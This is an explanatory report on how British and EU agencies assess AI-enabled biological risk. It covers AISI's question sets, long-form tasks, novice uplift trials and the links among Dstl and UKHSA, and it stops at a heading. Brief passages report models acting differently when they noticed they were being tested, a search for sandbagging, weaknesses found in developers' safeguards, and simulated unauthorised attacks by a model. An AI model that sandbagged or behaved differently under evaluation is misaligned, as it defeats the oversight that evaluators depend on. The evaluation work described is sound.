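# How health security agencies and AI safety institutes in Britain and the EU coordinate on AI-enabled biological risk

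## AI-enabled biological risk and the agencies concerned

AI-enabled biological risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence makes it easier for people to cause harm with pathogens or toxins, deliberately or by accident. Two kinds of AI model matter here. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about biology, plan experiments and suggest why one failed. Biological design models learn from protein or genome sequences, and scientists use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to propose new ones. In Britain and the European Union, the public bodies that examine AI models are mostly separate from those that deal with outbreaks and biological weapons, so neither group can judge the risk well alone.

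### Advice and design

General-purpose models cause concern mainly because they could increase the number of people able to attempt something dangerous. Laboratory work depends on skills that textbooks teach poorly, and a model that answers follow-up questions at any hour might replace some of the training a person would otherwise need. *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a UK government progress report on its 2023 strategy, warns that AI, gene sequencing, DNA synthesis and laboratory robots together give more people the skills and knowledge for high-risk research at low cost. It counts both attacks and accidents by careless users among the consequences.

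How much such advice matters depends on what the person could have done without it. Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. In its work on crime, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, looks for "significant uplift over what is currently possible with internet or darkweb use", according to its *Our Research Agenda*. For cyberattacks, the institute plans studies comparing how far one group of less skilled people gets with an AI model and how far another gets with only the internet. It publishes no such detail about biology, which falls under "dual-use science", a topic the agenda names but does not cover.

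Suppose 10 people in 100 finish a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 15 in 100 finish it with a model's help. The uplift is five percentage points, and the success rate is one and a half times the baseline. When the baseline is very low, a small absolute uplift can be a large relative one. A rise from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, for example, triples the success rate but adds only two successes per 100 people. A model can also score highly on a biology exam and give little uplift, if its users could have looked up the same facts or if the hard part was the laboratory work. Biological knowledge and uplift therefore need separate evidence. AISI claimed some evidence of both in December 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that models were beating PhD-level researchers on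 knowledge tests and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work.

Design models raise a different concern. People who can use them well usually have scientific training already, and the fear is that the models will help them get further than before. The benefits are easier to document than the harms. The UK government credits a University of Cambridge team with the first entirely AI-designed vaccine, which the team intends to work against whole families of viruses. It also describes software at the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the body that detects and responds to infectious disease. The software predicts which strains of bird flu might jump to people, which helps surveillance teams decide what to watch for. The same prediction could interest someone who wanted to cause such a jump, so a model's intended purpose is a poor guide to its danger.

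The two kinds of model are already less distinct than their definitions suggest, because a general-purpose model can help someone operate a specialist one. With either kind, someone must still make the physical material before a design or set of instructions can cause harm. Controls can therefore also be applied outside the AI model, for instance at companies that manufacture DNA to order.

### Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks

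British policy groups biological threats by origin. Natural threats include antibiotic-resistant bacteria and infections that spread from animals. Accidental threats come from laboratories, and the UK government expects more of them as the number of high-containment laboratories grows. Deliberate threats come from hostile states, terrorists or others who want to do harm. AI misuse is mostly relevant to accidental and deliberate threats, but the health agencies have gained most of their experience from natural disease.

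That practice carries over, because doctors often cannot tell where a pathogen came from in the first days of an outbreak. Before its origin is known, laboratories have to identify it, epidemiologists have to trace who has it, and patients need a *medical countermeasure*, the official term for a vaccine, treatment, diagnostic test or protective product used against a health threat. For example, UKHSA has led a system that collects and analyses wastewater from 31 sites to look for 12 priority pathogens. The UK government thinks analysts may detect maliciously released organisms as well as natural ones if they read all the genetic material in a sample, a technique called metagenomics.

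Natural outbreaks can also draw in the armed forces. After hantavirus broke out on the cruise ship MV Hondius in April 2026, UKHSA led a response that included the Foreign Office, the National Health Service and the Ministry of Defence. The responders sent a mobile laboratory to Saint Helena, and military medics parachuted into Tristan da Cunha with supplies.

The work is split between agencies when someone has to establish the source. In Britain, defence agencies are responsible for microbial forensics, the study of biological evidence to find out where an organism came from and whether anyone altered it. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency, leads a national consortium of laboratories that does this work. A finding of deliberate release would then involve the police, intelligence agencies and perhaps the bodies that oversee the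 chemical and biological weapons treaties. Britain raised the case of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with these treaty bodies after it and four European partners concluded from biological samples that Russia had poisoned him with the toxin epibatidine.

### The institutions

Seven bodies do most of the work on AI-enabled biological risk in Britain and the EU. The last column of the table covers only powers specifically over AI developers. It excludes the general powers that a health or defence agency may have in an emergency.

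| Body | Parent | Main task | Kind of expertise | Legal power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI), UK | Cabinet Office, under a transfer announced in 2026; previously the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests advanced AI models and studies how to reduce their risks | Machine learning, with specialists in fields such as biology and cyber security | None; developers give access voluntarily |
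| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), UK | Ministry of Defence | Research for defence and security | Chemical and biological weapons, detection, microbial forensics | None |
| UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) | Department of Health and Social Care | Prevents, detects and responds to infectious disease and other health hazards | Pathogens, disease surveillance, diagnostics, outbreak response | None |
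| Cabinet Office, UK | Serves the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Coordinates biological security across departments; leads on AI strategy | Policy, crisis management, risk information | None specific to AI models |
| AI Office, EU | European Commission | Supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act | AI evaluation, regulation | Yes: the Commission, acting through it, can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines |
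| Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), EU | European Commission | Secures medical countermeasures | Procurement, stockpiles, supply chains, threat assessment | None |
| European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) | None; a separate EU agency | Monitors and assesses infectious disease threats | Epidemiology, disease surveillance | None |

AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. It also promised a partnership with Dstl to assess the most advanced models. In the summer of 2026, a new government broke up AISI's parent department.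 Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI was to move to the Cabinet Office along with responsibility for AI strategy.

The move brings AISI into the Cabinet Office, which already coordinated the Biological Security Strategy. The Cabinet Office also leads on national exercises, response plans and the Biothreats Radar, a tool that gives 14 departments and agencies live information on biological incidents. The strategy makes UKHSA responsible for biosurveillance and diagnostics, and the Ministry of Defence responsible for forensics. It gives AISI no outcome to lead, and the 2026 progress report mentions the institute as the publisher of a yearly study of AI capabilities. Sharing a department should make cooperation easier, but it is weak evidence that the biologists and the model testers talk to each other.

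AISI's link to Dstl is better documented publicly than any link to UKHSA. AISI's research agenda lists Dstl, the National Cyber Security Centre and "the national security community" among its government partners, but does not mention UKHSA. The omission could mean that UKHSA plays a small part, or only that its role is undocumented. It is hard to tell which, because AISI states that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods, and the government does not disclose some work under the Biological Security Strategy.

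The legal position is clearer in the EU. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with heavier duties for the most capable models. The Commission enforces these duties through the AI Office. HERA, the Commission's health emergency department, and ECDC, the EU's disease control agency, deal with health threats whatever their cause, but neither supervises AI companies.

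### Two organisations at Porton Down

Dstl and UKHSA both have laboratories at Porton Down, in Wiltshire, but they are separate organisations that answer to different ministers. Dstl does defence research. In 2018 its scientists at the site analysed samples of Novichok, the nerve agent that Russia used on British soil. UKHSA studies dangerous pathogens and vaccines for public health. It says it also covers harm from chemicals, radiation and environmental hazards (UK Health Security Agency, 2021), so its interests overlap with Dstl's well beyond infectious disease.

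The government plans to end this arrangement by moving UKHSA's Porton Down laboratories to Harlow in Essex. A new centre there will also house the agency's laboratories from Colindale in north London, under a July 2025 plan set out in the UK government's *Huge biosecurity centre investment to boost pandemic protection*. The first facilities should open by the mid-2030s and the whole site by 2038, and UKHSA will keep both old sites running until then. Dstl will stay at Porton Down. Health minister Ashley Dalton confirmed in a written answer, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *UK Health Security Agency* (2025), that the move affects only UKHSA staff.

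The 2038 date is uncertain. The Treasury approved an outline case for a £530 million hub at Harlow in 2015. The National Audit Office's *Costs multiply as uncertainty dogs UK health security campus* reports that UKHSA and its predecessors had spent just over £400 million on the programme by October 2023, with little progress. In July 2026 the business case for the revived scheme was still awaiting final approval. The Construction Index's *Engagement opens for £1.2bn Harlow biosecurity campus* reports that UKHSA had meanwhile begun consulting potential builders for most of the campus. A separate agreement covers the building for its highest-containment laboratories.

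Dstl is expanding at Porton Down. The UK government's *New world-leading lab to be built at secretive UK research site* announces £580 million over four years for the agency's infrastructure, including a new laboratory for work on biological threats. Ministers have elsewhere presented the full sum as the cost of the laboratory alone, but this announcement is more detailed.

Both projects belong to the Network of National Biosecurity Centres, which the government announced in its 2025 National Security Strategy. The third member is the Animal and Plant Health Agency, whose centre at Weybridge in Surrey should be fully working by 2034. According to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, a centre must be government-owned, provide a capability on which the country's biosecurity depends, have an international reputation, and be able to support the frontline response to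 an incident, for example with high-containment laboratories. The network is meant to strengthen and formalise the three agencies' existing collaboration, but in July 2026 the government still listed agreement on the main areas of collaboration as a task for the coming year.

AISI does not belong to the network. The closest thing to a link between frontier AI and the three agencies is the AI Biosecurity Lab, a new non-profit that will use AI to detect threats and develop countermeasures, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

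### Access, knowledge and authority

Judging a model's biological danger requires access to the model, preferably before its public release. AISI gets that access through voluntary agreements and has no legal power to compel a company to share anything (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). This weakness became visible in autumn 2026, after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI said in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October a minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The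 Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Access to AI models is of limited use without people who can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds alarming. AISI employs some biologists, but Dstl has deeper knowledge of weapons, and UKHSA has deeper knowledge of pathogens and outbreaks. In the EU, ECDC and HERA hold much of the comparable knowledge of disease and countermeasures.

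Somebody must then be able to act on the result, but no single body in Britain or the EU has access to the model, the biological knowledge and the power to act. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British AI policy, with a separate heading for the "power to stop". The EU's AI Office has legal authority over developers, but the EU's main disease agencies are outside it.

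## How the AI Security Institute tests models for biological capability

AISI tests what an AI model can do in biology in three main ways. It asks the model questions, sets it longer tasks such as writing laboratory instructions, and studies whether novices do better with the model's help, an effect called uplift. The studies with novices measure uplift directly, but they can take weeks, so AISI cannot run one for every new model. Asking the model questions is quick and cheap but provides little evidence about uplift.

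### Access to the models

AISI accesses models through an API, which lets its staff send requests to a model without holding a copy of it. Companies sometimes give this access before a model's release, and sometimes with different safeguards from those on the public version, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). AISI also tests models after release, and it had tested more than 30 systems by the time it published the report. The results go to the companies, to national security bodies and to foreign partners, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

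AISI often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen material), and it does not give models as much computing power as they could use while working on an answer. It warns that its results may therefore understate what a model can do. This warning has looked more important since mid-2026, when AISI reported that AI agents' measured ability changes when evaluators raise the usual limits on computing power.

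A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs of this and found none, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. The search could only catch sandbagging if the intention appeared in the model's written reasoning.

AISI did some of its early testing jointly with the United States. In April 2024 the two countries' AI safety institutes agreed to test models together, share research and access to models, and exchange experts. AISI lists two joint pre-release tests from later that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 AISI and the American institute's successor published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but it dealt with cyber capabilities. The 2024 agreement evidently did not guarantee access, since the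 White House reportedly asked companies in autumn 2026 to withhold new models from British testers.

### Expert-written questions

The question sets test whether a model can provide the knowledge that someone doing sensitive biology would need. In an early round, AISI (2024) asked five models more than 600 questions on chemistry and biology. AISI keeps the questions private, which makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data.

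*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how AISI writes questions to test models. AISI starts each question from a risk model, which describes who might do harm and what help that person would need. A question from a supposed layperson might contain a common misconception, while one from a supposed specialist might combine two fields of research. AISI revises its risk models with help from government experts and reports its results back to them.

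Models write their own answers, usually 100 to 400 words long, because multiple choice would let them find the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. A second language model compares each answer with written guidance and marks it correct, partly correct, incorrect or refused. AISI typically collects five answers to each question and averages the grades, since a model may answer differently each time.

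Human experts check the automated grader. When AISI tests a much stronger model or one from an unfamiliar family, the experts typically grade 50 of its answers for each question set. Staff then compare the experts' grades with the automated ones using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. AISI's finished question sets usually reach 0.75 to 0.90, so the grader is reliable enough to compare models but will get some individual answers wrong.

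People also answer the questions to provide a baseline for the models' scores. When AISI paid a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, some participants typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard. Careless answers like these lower the human baseline and make a model look better than it is. AISI says it has reduced the problem by working with people it knows well.

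AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives results for two sets of more than 280 questions each. It also gives separate results for the troubleshooting questions in those sets, which are about experiments that have gone wrong. The last row of the table covers a separate test. Each question in it shows a photograph, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish, and asks for the kind of advice a novice would want.

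| Test | Human baseline score | Best models by late 2025 | When models first passed the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Up to 60% above the baseline | Early 2024 |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Above the baseline, by less than in biology | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% above the baseline | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the baseline | Mid-2025 |

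The percentages in the third column are relative. A score 60% above 38% is about 61%, so the best models still lost more than a third of the marks in biology. For troubleshooting, the same calculation gives just over 80%. The human baseline group was also more mixed than "PhD-level experts" implies. For the biology and chemistry questions, AISI accepted "equivalent professionals", such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may have done little laboratory work.

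Even a perfect score would not show that a model could guide someone through an experiment, because each question is separate, whereas a project requires a long series of decisions that depend on one another. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology described AISI's results as "controlled tests, not real-world use".

### Longer scientific tasks

AISI designed its longer tasks to fill part of that gap. It asks a model for complete instructions for reaching a practical goal, a job that would take a human expert several hours. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) explains the method with a harmless example, in which the model has to describe how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants.

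The model may work alone, search the web, or read relevant papers that experts have chosen. In some versions, a second copy of the model criticises the first attempt, and the model then revises it. An automated grader scores the final answer from 0 to 10 on a scale that experts wrote. To get at least one point on the petunia task, the model must identify the enzyme that the pesticide attacks and place the new gene in the chloroplast, because pollen does not normally carry chloroplast genes. Higher scores require details of how to do the work and what to do if it fails. Answers that score below 5 lack something essential, and AISI calls those that score 5 or more "feasible". The grader marks each answer ten times and reports the median.

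By this measure, 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview were feasible, as were 61% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then checked a small sample of the answers that the grader had passed and downgraded more than 70% of them, most often because the model had proposed a generic vector (the DNA that carries the new gene into the plant). The scale required a named vector, but the grader had applied this requirement less strictly than the experts did.

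The disagreement makes 86% a poor estimate of how many of the instructions would work. The experts' lower marks are not much better, because the experts followed the scale strictly instead of using their own judgement. Pencharz and colleagues wondered whether naming the vector mattered to success. They also acknowledged that only a few experts had helped set the pass mark, and that the grader sometimes invented details that were not in the answer.

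The Trends Report applies the method to three tasks, in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. Models first produced feasible protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) in late 2024. AISI then had some tried in a laboratory and found that they could work. Laboratory testing is better evidence than a grader's score, but AISI chose which protocols to check, so the results do not show what share of them would succeed.

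AISI also tests AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search and carry out several steps without help. It asks them to design plasmids, the circular pieces of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. By late 2025, agents could find the necessary sequences in online databases even when the instructions did not name them, but they struggled to complete a whole design. AISI thinks that AI help could still cut the work from weeks to days. The output is a text file, so the test does not measure whether anyone could make or use the DNA. AISI withholds its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check how hard the tasks are.

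### What AISI sought from outside

In August 2024, AISI's parent department, DSIT, invited bids for a 12-month contract to help with this work, worth £950,000 before VAT, with a possible six-month extension. The procurement notice, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), lists three services: calibration of automated graders, support for human uplift studies, and "compliance evaluations".

The first two need the most specialist labour. Someone with the right scientific training has to mark answers by hand before AISI can trust the automated grader, and uplift studies need participants, supervisors and sometimes laboratories. The notice does not define a compliance evaluation, but it is probably a test of whether a model goes along with requests it should refuse, since AISI uses "compliance" in that sense elsewhere.

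The notice shows what AISI wanted but not what it received, because it names no supplier and reserves the department's right not to award the contract. It also states that all AISI's biological evaluation research will use "peaceful applications of biology". This explains the choice of tasks such as the petunia, and means that AISI has to judge a model's danger partly by its performance on related but harmless work.

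### Studies with novices

Human uplift studies compare people using AI with people using only the internet. Pencharz and colleagues call them the "gold standard" and say that AISI has run several. The best-known result is on viral recovery, the production of a virus from its genetic material. AISI reported that non-experts who used leading AI models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol than those with the internet alone, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

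Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely", but AISI's figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, their odds were 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a probability of 54%, which is 2.7 times as likely. If only 2% of the internet group succeeded, the same ratio would mean about 9% with AI, or more than four times as likely. AISI did not publish the two groups' success rates with the ratio, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. The effect is large either way, but it was measured on written protocols.

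AISI has published much less about laboratory work. The Trends Report mentions internal studies in which novices with access to a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It does not report how many people took part or how well novices did without AI. The second omission matters more, because some novices succeed with only the internet.

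*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in the United States of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial in summer 2025 without AISI. It randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with nobody to teach them. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

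The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be meaningful. AISI's statement about its own novices would be just as true of the four people in the AI group, so it is not evidence of uplift until AISI publishes the results of a control group.

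On other measures the AI group did somewhat better. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps that made up the work, 21 were completed by a larger share of the AI group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small harmful effect and a substantial benefit.

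The trial also had less statistical power than its size suggests. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It therefore cannot rule out a moderate effect on those tasks, although it would probably have detected an effect as large as AISI's 4.7. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that a large effect was unlikely but that AI may have helped modestly with individual tasks.

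### Why the written and laboratory results differ

Both results can be right. A person needs more than a feasible protocol to succeed in a laboratory, and AI may help much more with the protocol than with the rest. In the earlier example, AI raises the share of people who can write a feasible protocol from 20% to 54%. If only one in ten of those people has the manual skill to carry it out, and nobody succeeds without a feasible protocol, then 2% of the internet group and 5.4% of the AI group would succeed in the laboratory. With 75 people in each group, that is one or two successes in the internet group and about four in the AI group, and a trial of this size would probably miss the difference.

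Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show things that are hard to describe in text, such as how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Over eight weeks, participants with only the internet also had time to find instructions, fail and try again, which would narrow any early advantage from AI.

Novices may also get worse answers than the tests suggest. An expert who writes test questions can use the right terms and recognise a wrong answer, but a beginner often can do neither. In the American trial, the models gave useful instructions for growing cells but frequently proposed incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. During the trial, the AI group became less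 convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

Hong and colleagues found no link between how much participants used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture, whereas in AISI's internal studies, participants who used AI more were more likely to succeed. Differences in the tasks, models and participants may explain the conflict. AI use may also not have caused the success in AISI's studies, since people whose experiments are going well have more reason to keep asking questions.

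Neither body of evidence shows how much a determined attacker would gain. The trial's tasks were easier than the work would be in practice, because participants received a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models dated from mid-2025, so people with more practice and newer models might gain more.

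### Safeguards and models released in 2026

AISI also tests developers' safeguards meant to prevent misuse. By December 2025, it had found weaknesses in every system it had tested, but these weaknesses do not show that the resulting answers are accurate or that a novice could use them.

There is little public evidence on the biological capabilities of newer models. AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, but its list of publications included no second edition by 17 November 2026. AISI's 2026 posts on named models covered the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations, but none was about biology. The two posts that AISI filed under chemistry and biology in October 2026 were about specialist biological models and tools.

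AISI still tests general-purpose models for biological risk. The Trends Report says that the institute continues to assess other capabilities relevant to chemical and biological misuse, and to compare models with the developers' own risk thresholds. Its May 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers tests of high-risk capabilities. Some findings may appear in developers' system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, rather than on AISI's website.

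Secrecy is a likely reason for the gap. The Trends Report deliberately avoided naming models or companies, and detailed biological results could help a would-be attacker choose a model. The UK government says that AISI's findings inform work with national security partners, and that "defence science agencies" work closely with the institute. Those agencies may well have seen biological results for 2026 models that the public has not.

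## What Dstl and UKHSA know, and how it reaches the AI Security Institute

Dstl and UKHSA can both help AISI judge how much a model's answers about biology matter. Dstl knows what makes an organism or toxin usable as a weapon, how much harm a release could do, and how to investigate one afterwards. UKHSA knows how dangerous pathogens behave in laboratories, in patients and in populations. By 2026 AISI described both agencies as partners in its research. The public evidence comes mostly from ministers' statements and job advertisements, so it shows that the three bodies deal with each other but gives little idea of how much.

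### Weapons and forensics at Dstl

Dstl employs about 4,800 people at Porton Down and at Portsdown Hill in Hampshire, most of them scientists, engineers and analysts. Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* lists chemical and biological defence among the agency's "critical sovereign capabilities", meaning those Britain wants to have without depending on allies. Dstl also has its own AI specialists.

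Any good microbiologist can check whether a model's account of how to grow a bacterium is accurate, but judging whether it brings anyone closer to a weapon takes other knowledge, since many organisms that make people ill would make poor weapons. Hazard assessment, which estimates how many people a release would harm and how badly, helps with that judgement. Dstl's advice could help AISI avoid testing for knowledge that sounds alarming but has little practical use, and point it towards questions that look dull but matter more. Dstl's scientists are therefore obvious candidates for the unnamed government experts who help AISI revise its risk models.

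The agency's forensic work has a higher public profile. It leads the UK Microbial Forensics Consortium, a network of forensic laboratories. According to the UK government, the consortium completed its first exercise in detecting genetic engineering from computer data in the year to July 2026. The Public Health Agency of Canada helped with the exercise, which was meant to set a baseline for later improvement. A £1.5 million research competition has contributed to new methods for finding anomalies in genome sequences and recognising laboratory-grown organisms. The laboratories now share one analysis tool and have draft guidance on how to raise an alert and keep samples usable as evidence.

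Forensic scientists could tell AISI whether an organism designed with AI would still carry recognisable signs of engineering. This matters for deterrence because a state that expects investigators to identify it has more reason to hold back. A model that made attribution harder could therefore increase the risk even if it did not help anyone make a weapon. The consortium plans to declare an "initial operating capability" in 2027 and has not finished evaluating its new analytical tools, some of which use AI.

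Dstl also works on natural disease. It has a joint programme with The Pandemic Institute, a research organisation in Liverpool, and the UK government quotes the institute's director as hoping that the tools they develop will help prevent future pandemics. Expertise in weapons and disease is therefore not split cleanly between Dstl and UKHSA.

### Pathogens and outbreaks at UKHSA

UKHSA's scientists handle dangerous pathogens in high-containment laboratories, so they know how long the work takes trained people and what tends to go wrong. The agency also identifies priority pathogens. In the UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026), officials seek AI tools for developing tests, treatments and vaccines, with a likely focus on these pathogens and on novel threats. AISI could use the same priorities to choose what to ask a model about, but it would need to adjust them,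 because a public health agency ranks pathogens partly by how likely they are to spread naturally, and an attacker might rank them differently.

UKHSA has AI software that predicts which bird flu strains might jump to people, as well as AI tools for studying drug resistance in tuberculosis. The UK government plans to extend this work as environmental surveillance develops. Scientists who use such tools can compare predictions with later laboratory results to find out how often the software is wrong. The AI Security Institute (AISI) needs this kind of evidence. In a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, AISI sought someone to investigate whether specialist models that perform well on a computer also produce meaningful results in experiments. UKHSA's experience would help answer that question if the agency keeps records of its tools'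 errors and can share them.

The agency can also estimate how soon doctors would notice an unusual infection. Eighteen NHS sites are setting up metagenomic testing services for patients with severe respiratory illness. Diagnosis has taken seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests. UKHSA leads a national platform that receives data from eight large hospital sites. The platform detected a microbe suspected of causing disease in over 90% of about 900 samples received between October 2025 and March 2026.

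These figures matter to AISI because the harm from an attack depends partly on how long it goes unnoticed. But they are only a rough guide to how well the service would detect a deliberate release, because most British hospitals do not yet have it, and a method that works well on ordinary winter infections might do worse on an organism nobody has seen before.

UKHSA had formed its own view of the dangers of AI by May 2024, six months after AISI opened. In a board paper, UKHSA (2024) asked its advisers to comment on "our assessment of the risks posed by AI to health security", a phrase that could cover false medical information or faulty diagnostic software as well as biological weapons. In a later paper, UKHSA (2025) asked for comments on its use of AI and its AI strategy, but did not ask separately about risk. Neither paper establishes that AISI received UKHSA's assessment.

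### Whether health expertise helps with deliberate misuse

There is a reasonable case for giving health agencies only a small role in this work. Their scientists mostly study organisms that nobody designed to hurt people. Dstl better understands how weapons are produced, stored and delivered, and the intelligence agencies know more about who might want to use them. Sharing sensitive results with more organisations also increases the risk of a leak.

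The British government's division of responsibility is consistent with this view. In January 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that four departments manage the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and define the thresholds for harm. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists them as the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence. The list omits the Department of Health and Social Care, UKHSA's parent department.

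The main reply is that health scientists know where laboratory work fails. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* calls the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point" and adds that people have often overlooked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing a job and cannot easily write down. The American trial of novices supports this, since very few people in either group completed all three main laboratory tasks.

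How much a model helps a beginner depends on which steps it helps with. Suppose a harmless project has five steps, all of which must work at the first attempt. A beginner with a 90% chance of success at each of four steps and a 10% chance at the fifth has about a 6.6% chance of finishing. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise this only to 10%, while one that raised the hard step from 10% to 50% would raise it to about 33%. The first model would help with more of the work and might well score higher on a general biology test, but the second would be far more useful. Someone who has watched many experiments fail is more likely to know which step to test.

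However, experienced scientists can misjudge how well beginners will do. Even the designers of the American trial greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the main tasks. Professionals may have forgotten what they once found difficult, or may work in laboratories where someone else has already solved the awkward problems. UKHSA's scientists would probably be better at naming the steps that could go wrong than at predicting how many novices would get past them.

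Like UKHSA, Dstl and the universities have plenty of laboratory experience, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is hiring to build its own. In its job advert *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, AISI asks for someone who can reason about "tacit knowledge, real-world bottlenecks and the difference between theoretical and practically meaningful risk". The person should be able to separate scientifically meaningful model answers from those that are "merely plausible-sounding", and AISI counts laboratory experience with viruses as an advantage.

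The strongest reason to include UKHSA is its knowledge of what would happen after a release. A virologist at AISI can judge whether a protocol would work, but UKHSA has current information about how fast the health system would detect an outbreak and what it could do for patients. The same model capability is more dangerous if it concerns a disease that hospitals would miss or could not treat. Health expertise also matters for accidents, which a careless user could cause without any interest in weapons.

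### Routes between the agencies

The table grades the public evidence for each way Dstl's or UKHSA's knowledge could reach AISI. "Documented" means an official source describes the link, and "indicated" means evidence points to the link but doesn't describe it. "Not found" means no public evidence was found, which is weak evidence that the link doesn't exist because the government keeps some of this work secret.

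| Route | Dstl | UKHSA |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership with AISI | Documented, without terms | Indicated |
| Joint research or shared data | Indicated | Indicated |
| Recruitment of former staff | Indicated | Indicated |
| Loan or secondment of current staff | Not found | Not found |
| Work commissioned by AISI | Not found | Not found |
| Joint bodies | Documented for AI and cyber security; not found for biology | Not found |
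| Classified briefing | Indicated | Not found |

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament about the Dstl partnership in February 2025, according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He did not mention UKHSA.

AISI's research agenda does not mention UKHSA, but AISI named the agency in a job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, that closed in July 2026. The successful applicant would manage technical work with "government partners (Dstl, UKHSA, MOD, and others)", including data-sharing arrangements, joint projects and access to classified computing. The advertisement is the strongest public evidence of a working link among AISI, Dstl and UKHSA, and it makes it less likely that UKHSA is missing from the agenda because it plays no part.

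Some of the work listed in the job advertisement may have been only planned. The advertisement also does not distinguish between the partners' roles, so AISI could be running experiments with Dstl and only discussing data with UKHSA. The relationships seem to be more than occasional, however, because AISI has other staff who communicate research results to partners and wanted this manager to concentrate on the research.

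#### Recruitment and temporary moves

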